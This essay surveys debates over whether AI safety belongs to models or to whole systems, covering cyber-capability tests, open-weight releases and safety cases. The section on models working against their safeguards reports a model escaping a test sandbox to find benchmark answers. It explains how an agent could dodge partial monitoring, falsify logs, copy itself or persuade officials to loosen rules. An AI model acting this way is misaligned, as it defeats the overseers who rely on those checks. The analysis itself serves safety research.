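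*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, December 2026) reports tests of both models on simulated computer networks by Britain's AI Security Institute. The models did about equally well on three new networks, and neither completed the hardest. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to selected organisations in June, and by November anyone could download a model with similar hacking abilities, so the restriction gave defenders about five months to fix flaws. How long such a restriction remains useful depends on what other companies release, which is outside both the model and its safeguards.

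Narayanan and Kapoor recommend judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing tools. By this measure, publishing a model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro would have added more risk in June than in December, even with identical weights. Moonshot says it aims not to push the limits of hacking ability with open weights, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But a company could follow this rule with every release, adding little marginal risk each time, while the total risk kept growing along with the best closed models.

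*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) recommends combining controls on training data, changes to the trained model and safeguards around it, because each can fail in a different way. For example, Moonshot's data removal left most of the skill in place, and Anthropic's filters would not protect anyone if someone stole the weights.

### A model that works against its safeguards

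So far, the danger has come from people who misuse a model. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, also worry about models that pursue aims nobody meant to give them. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* compares a model to a hard disk. Asking whether a disk is safe by itself makes no sense, because the answer depends on whether a hospital keeps its only copy of the patient records there or has other copies elsewhere. But an AI agent, unlike a hard disk, might interfere with the other copies if it could edit the files and had learned to get results in ways its developers did not intend.

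A milder version of this has already happened. Constantin reports that in August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped from a test sandbox and looked up a benchmark's answers online. As far as anyone can tell, the escape was aimed only at a better score, but it got past a barrier the testers were relying on.

A model's dispositions (how it tends to act) can change how well its safeguards work. Suppose a monitoring program checks 95 percent of an agent's actions and catches every harmful action it checks. If the agent makes 100 harmful mistakes at random, about 5 get through. If the agent can tell which actions go unchecked and misbehaves only there, all 100 get through the same monitor. An agent that behaved this way would weaken almost any safeguards, wherever it was used.

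Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes misalignment that depends on the context from misalignment that is "pervasive". It rates unknown, severe misalignment of the pervasive kind as "very unlikely", but rates catastrophic harm from it as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If, for illustration, there were a 1 percent chance that the problem exists and a 60 percent chance that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe would be at most 0.4 percent. That figure is low almost entirely because of the claim that the model is unlikely to have the problem.

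The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by the evaluation group METR assessed the risk of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run without authorisation, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

System safety treats a model's bad disposition as one more fact about a component. Carlucci and colleagues list, as one hazard, safeguards that "do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy level" of the model. The corresponding constraint is that safeguards must match or exceed the model's capabilities and autonomy at all times. The method does not require components to be passive. Banks, for example, have always had to allow for dishonest cashiers, and they do so by requiring two signatures and sending auditors who do not report to the branch.

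Systems thinking can also help analysts find where control of an AI could fail. An AI agent could interfere with anything its controllers rely on, for example by falsifying its logs, copying itself to a computer that nobody monitors, or persuading a manager or legislator to relax a rule. On this account, people lose control of AI gradually as one check after another weakens, and analysts can examine each check beforehand. A company that automates its research also loses employees who might have noticed and reported a problem.

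This is a good answer to the claim that systems methods have no place for a hostile component, but it doesn't supply the measurements needed to apply the constraint. Nobody can match safeguards to a model's abilities if the model hides them, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that a model may have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes. Carlucci and colleagues point out that tests of how inclined a model is to misbehave are still too immature to provide reliable figures, and that no one can estimate the rate of catastrophic loss of control from past cases because none has happened.

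### Safety that comes from weakness

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models had been low in July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They attributed less of the low risk to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

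Lack of capability is the closest thing to safety that a model can have by itself, because a model that can't plan a catastrophe can't do so in any setting. Kimi K3's limited capability made it somewhat safer. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in tests by the American and British governments, according to NIST, but on average it reached only step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

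This kind of safety does not last, because developers keep trying to make models more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looked at a different danger, that AI could greatly speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

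A model's lack of ability also protects people only from harms that require ability. Uber's driving software could not have planned to harm anyone, but a car it was driving hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, partly because the software failed to classify her correctly.

### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, try to connect downstream and upstream safety work. Downstream safety is traditional safety engineering, which assesses a product in the setting where people use it. A humanoid robot in a care home might need a limit on its grip because it touches frail people. In a factory, the same robot might mainly need a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they come near. In upstream safety, the developers of large models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or evading human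 control, without any particular application in mind.

Engineers have tried to assess the safety of parts before knowing how they will be used. The car standard ISO 26262 allows for this and calls such a part a "safety element out of context". One example was an electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, or one to each front wheel and one to the rear axle, or use motors only at the back. The engineers had to analyse every arrangement, which was harder than analysing one actual car. A language model has far more possible uses, so nobody could analyse them all.

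McDermid and colleagues still think that each tradition has something to offer the other. Google DeepMind's safety framework sets thresholds for four dangerous abilities: autonomy, biology, cybersecurity and speeding up AI research. A safety engineer would notice that speeding up AI research could be a common cause of the other three. McDermid and colleagues also suggest how a target number of "incidents" could make sense when even one catastrophe would be too many. A company could count an incident each time a safeguard has to act. If an attack must get past three independent safeguards that each miss 1 in 100, then 10,000 incidents at the first safeguard would mean about 100 at the second, one at the third and a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe. The counts at the earlier safeguards could therefore warn the company before a catastrophe happened. As with Bhopal's safeguards, the calculation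 fails if the same trick defeats all three.

Both traditions can contribute to a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. McDermid and colleagues describe a proposal for AI models in which a developer may argue that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, that control measures would prevent one, or that the model could cause one but is trustworthy enough not to. METR's October verdict relied mostly on the first of these arguments. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) proposes a whole-system safety case for both narrow and general-purpose AI, which would also cover issues such as privacy and fairness.

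The developer of an AI model that rates patients in an emergency department might report how often the model misses sepsis and say that it has not tested the model on children. The hospital would need this information to argue that its use of the model is safe, but it would also have to show that nurses take new readings often enough and that children go to a doctor instead of being rated by the model. If the developer later changed the model, the hospital would have to check which parts of its argument still held.

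### The verbal disagreement and the real one

Some of this dispute is about what words mean. People can mean several things when they call safety a property of a model, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds no consensus even on which research topics count as AI safety.

| Possible meaning | Do the two sides disagree? |
|---|---|
| A good enough model is safe whatever people do with it | Hardly. Anthropic would not need to verify Mythos users if it believed this |
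| Changing a model can make losses less likely | No. Narayanan and Kapoor want models to refuse some requests |
| A model can be dangerous in nearly every setting | Partly. It depends on whether safeguards could contain it |
| Tests of a model alone can show that it is safe to release | Yes |

The third and fourth rows raise two questions that a better definition would not settle. One is whether safeguards would hold against a capable model that tried to get past them. If they would hold, the model's dispositions are one hazard among many. Otherwise, no hospital or company could use the model safely, and it would be fair to call the model itself unsafe. A company can investigate this by instructing a model to get past the safeguards and counting how often it succeeds, although a more capable model might find ways that this one missed.

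Tests before release may not reliably predict how a model behaves afterwards. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could seem safe to its developers but be unsafe when other people use it. Tests of ability may also miss what a model can do once customers connect it to tools that the testers never tried.

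The dispute also affects who is liable when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people keep treating safety as a property of models because it would be convenient if it were one. A company could then guarantee its model and be liable only if the guarantee failed. Without such a guarantee, they admit, nobody has a good account of how to divide liability for misuse. They think developers should morally bear some of the costs, and suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. That would work for companies such as Anthropic that run their own models, but it would do little about an attacker who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro and hosts it, since the attacker would be responsible for the monitoring and reporting.
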